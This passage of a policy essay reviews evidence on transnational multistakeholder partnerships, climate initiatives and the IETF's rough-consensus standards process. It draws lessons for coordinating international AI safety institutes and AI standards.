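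Pattberg and Widerberg (2015) summarise the results in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*. More than five years after the launch, about 38% of the partnerships had little or no measurable output. Of those that produced something, 86, or roughly 42%, were doing work not directly related to their stated goals. Pattberg and Widerberg count 211 partnerships as inactive, unproductive or working outside their goals, though the percentages suggest a slightly higher number. Fewer than four in ten therefore produced something that matched what they had promised.

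Most partnerships also lacked basic resources. Only about 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space and 15% published a budget plan. An early study by Hale and Mauzerall, *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally*, found that governments supplied most of the money and less than 1% came from the private sector, although one purpose of the partnerships was to raise new funds. The partnerships also did little to include groups that previously had little influence. International organisations and state agencies led most of them, so the common fear that companies would take over was largely wrong.

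These figures give serious cause for concern about partnerships that start at a summit, but they do not isolate the effect of having no central body. Some partners may have signed up mainly for the publicity, and would have done no more with a secretariat. Formal organisations also often fail, as Gray's count of "zombies" among economic organisations shows. The researchers also relied on public evidence of activity, which partnerships with staff are more likely to publish.

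Pattberg and Widerberg name two highly effective exceptions, Gavi and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly managed forests. Both have a permanent staff and specific tasks. Gavi also has far more money than almost any of the Johannesburg partnerships, so its success is weak evidence about partnerships in general.

### Secretariats, precise rules and monitoring

Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann (2011), in *Explaining Variation in the Effectiveness of Transnational Energy Partnerships*, looked more closely at the 46 partnerships in the database that dealt with energy. They compared five that seemed most effective with five that were less successful. Pattberg and Widerberg cite this work as support for the view that professional management helps. Choosing cases by how well they did is a reasonable way to look for causes, but ten cases chosen this way cannot show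 how often well-managed partnerships fail.

Marianne Beisheim and Andrea Liese led a comparison of 21 partnerships, published as the book *Transnational Partnerships*. In related work they argue that partnerships do better when their rules are precise. For example, if members promised to publish the settings of every safety test within a month, others could see who had broken the promise and members would have more reason to spend money on keeping it, whereas a promise to "support responsible AI" would fit almost any behaviour. Pattberg and Widerberg call the link between a partnership's effectiveness and good management of its work a "robust finding".

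They also recommend regular monitoring and reporting, mainly so that partners can learn from mistakes. This is one of nine conditions for success that they drew from published research and discussed with large civil society organisations. The list summarises what researchers think matters, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Partners who already agree may find it easier to write precise rules and accept monitoring, in which case their existing agreement would explain part of the success.

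Climate initiatives often lack these features. In *Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives* (2017), Katharina Michaelowa and Axel Michaelowa examined more than a hundred, many run by cities, companies or campaign groups. They looked for an emissions target, an incentive to meet it, a baseline to measure against, and a procedure for monitoring and checking results. About half the initiatives had none of the four, and few had three or more. An initiative could still help by spreading information, but without a baseline or monitoring nobody could tell how much it had cut emissions.

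### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The strongest counter-example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a loose body of engineers that has written technical standards for the internet since 1986. Billions of people depend on its standards for exchanging data, delivering email and encrypting connections. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list and comment on a draft, and participants speak for themselves, even when an employer pays for their time.

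Working groups write the standards and decide by "rough consensus", which Pete Resnick explained in a 2014 IETF document, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. A group has to answer every objection but does not have to satisfy every objector. Five objectors might prevent rough consensus among a hundred supporters if they have identified a fault that nobody has dealt with. A proposal with five supporters and a hundred opponents might still have rough consensus if every technical objection has been answered. A company therefore gains little by filling the room with its own staff, and one government cannot block a text as it can in the IPCC.

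A standards body that refuses a request may be unable to stop another body from granting it. In 2016, for example, a group representing large American banks asked the IETF to keep an older method in the next version of the internet's main encryption standard, because the method let banks inspect traffic inside their own networks. The working group refused because the method also made recorded traffic easier to decrypt later, and the IETF published the standard without it in 2018. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then published a variant that allowed such inspection.

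The IETF has more structure than its reputation suggests. Area directors appoint the chairs of working groups, and the chairs judge whether a group has reached rough consensus. Together the directors form a steering group, which must approve a document before it becomes a standard. A committee selects the directors, and its voting members are drawn by lot from experienced volunteers. Participants can appeal against decisions. Paid staff and contractors organise meetings, edit documents and manage the money.

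| Question | The IETF |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Working groups, by rough consensus; a steering group approves standards |
| Can a member be bound against its will? | Objectors can lose the argument over a text, but nobody has to use a standard |
| Who directs the staff? | A separate administrative company, which does not decide what standards say |
| Who pays? | The Internet Society (a non-profit), meeting fees and sponsors; employers pay for many participants' time |
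| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Nobody, and governments have none either; anyone can take part as an individual |

The IETF is therefore a blended body, with a staffed centre and a steering group that can refuse to publish a text, which makes it a poor example of a network without any centre. It is still a counter-example to the idea that effective international rules need governments in charge.

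Companies adopt the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mainly because they gain by using what everyone else uses. A firm whose email system could not exchange messages with other systems would lose customers. Anyone can read and use the standards for free, and the engineers who write them often work for the firms that will put them into products. The IETF also wants evidence that a design works, so a specification can reach the highest level only after at least two independent implementations have worked together.

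In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization and the international telephone authorities developed a rival set of network standards with much more official support, and in 1990 the US government began to require them in its own purchasing. The internet's standards won anyway. They were already running on many machines, cheap software was available, and engineers could correct problems quickly. The US Defense Department had also paid for the early research and moved its own network to the internet's standards in 1983. The network form may have helped the IETF's standards win, but they also had a publicly funded head start.

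Adoption is much slower when the benefits go to someone else. In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block traffic with forged source addresses, which attackers use to flood their victims. An operator that does this pays for the work and mostly protects other people's networks, and many operators still don't do it. The IETF specified a new version of the internet's addressing system in 1995, but the old one is still widely used because firms found ways to cope with it. Both standards were good, but the IETF had no way to make anyone use them.

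### From local services to AI safety

The research on local services supports giving an AI body a dedicated coordinator. The safety institutes' first joint test shows why. Three teams got different scores for the same model because their software differed. The network has ten members whose tasks depend on one another, so by Provan and Kenis's table a separate office would suit it better than shared governance. Britain, as the network's coordinator, does part of what such an office would do.

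Other findings apply less well to international AI governance. Providence's clinics worked under a state that paid them directly, but no government has such authority over the United States and China. A funder of an international AI body has power only over members that need its money. States may also fear that a rival will use a shared finding to gain a military advantage, which clinics and housing charities do not worry about. The table suggests a lead organisation where trust is sparse and agreement is moderately low. The United States and China would hardly accept each other in that role, so the advice is hardest to follow where cooperation is most needed.

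Results are also harder to measure in AI. Researchers could ask patients how they were getting on, but an AI safety body succeeds partly by preventing accidents, and accidents that never happen are hard to count. The Dutch finding about age, if it applies here, suggests that people will judge AI bodies too early. The safety institutes' network turned two in November 2026. Governments will review the UN's scientific panel in September 2027, about 19 months after they appointed its members.

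The record of the Johannesburg partnerships is most relevant to pledges at AI summits, which also bring governments and companies together around broad aims. The safety institutes probably have better prospects than this record suggests, because they have their own staff and had produced a joint test before their network formally began. Follow-up is still a concern for them, since many of the Johannesburg partnerships continued to exist without doing what they had promised, and the institutes have not published another joint test since July 2025.

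The IETF's experience suggests that AI standards could spread without enforcement if they save work for everyone who adopts them. A shared format for test logs would do this, since developers and testers could compare results without rewriting software. A rule that a developer must delay a profitable model until safety tests are finished is more like the advice on forged addresses, because the developer bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to rivals, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.
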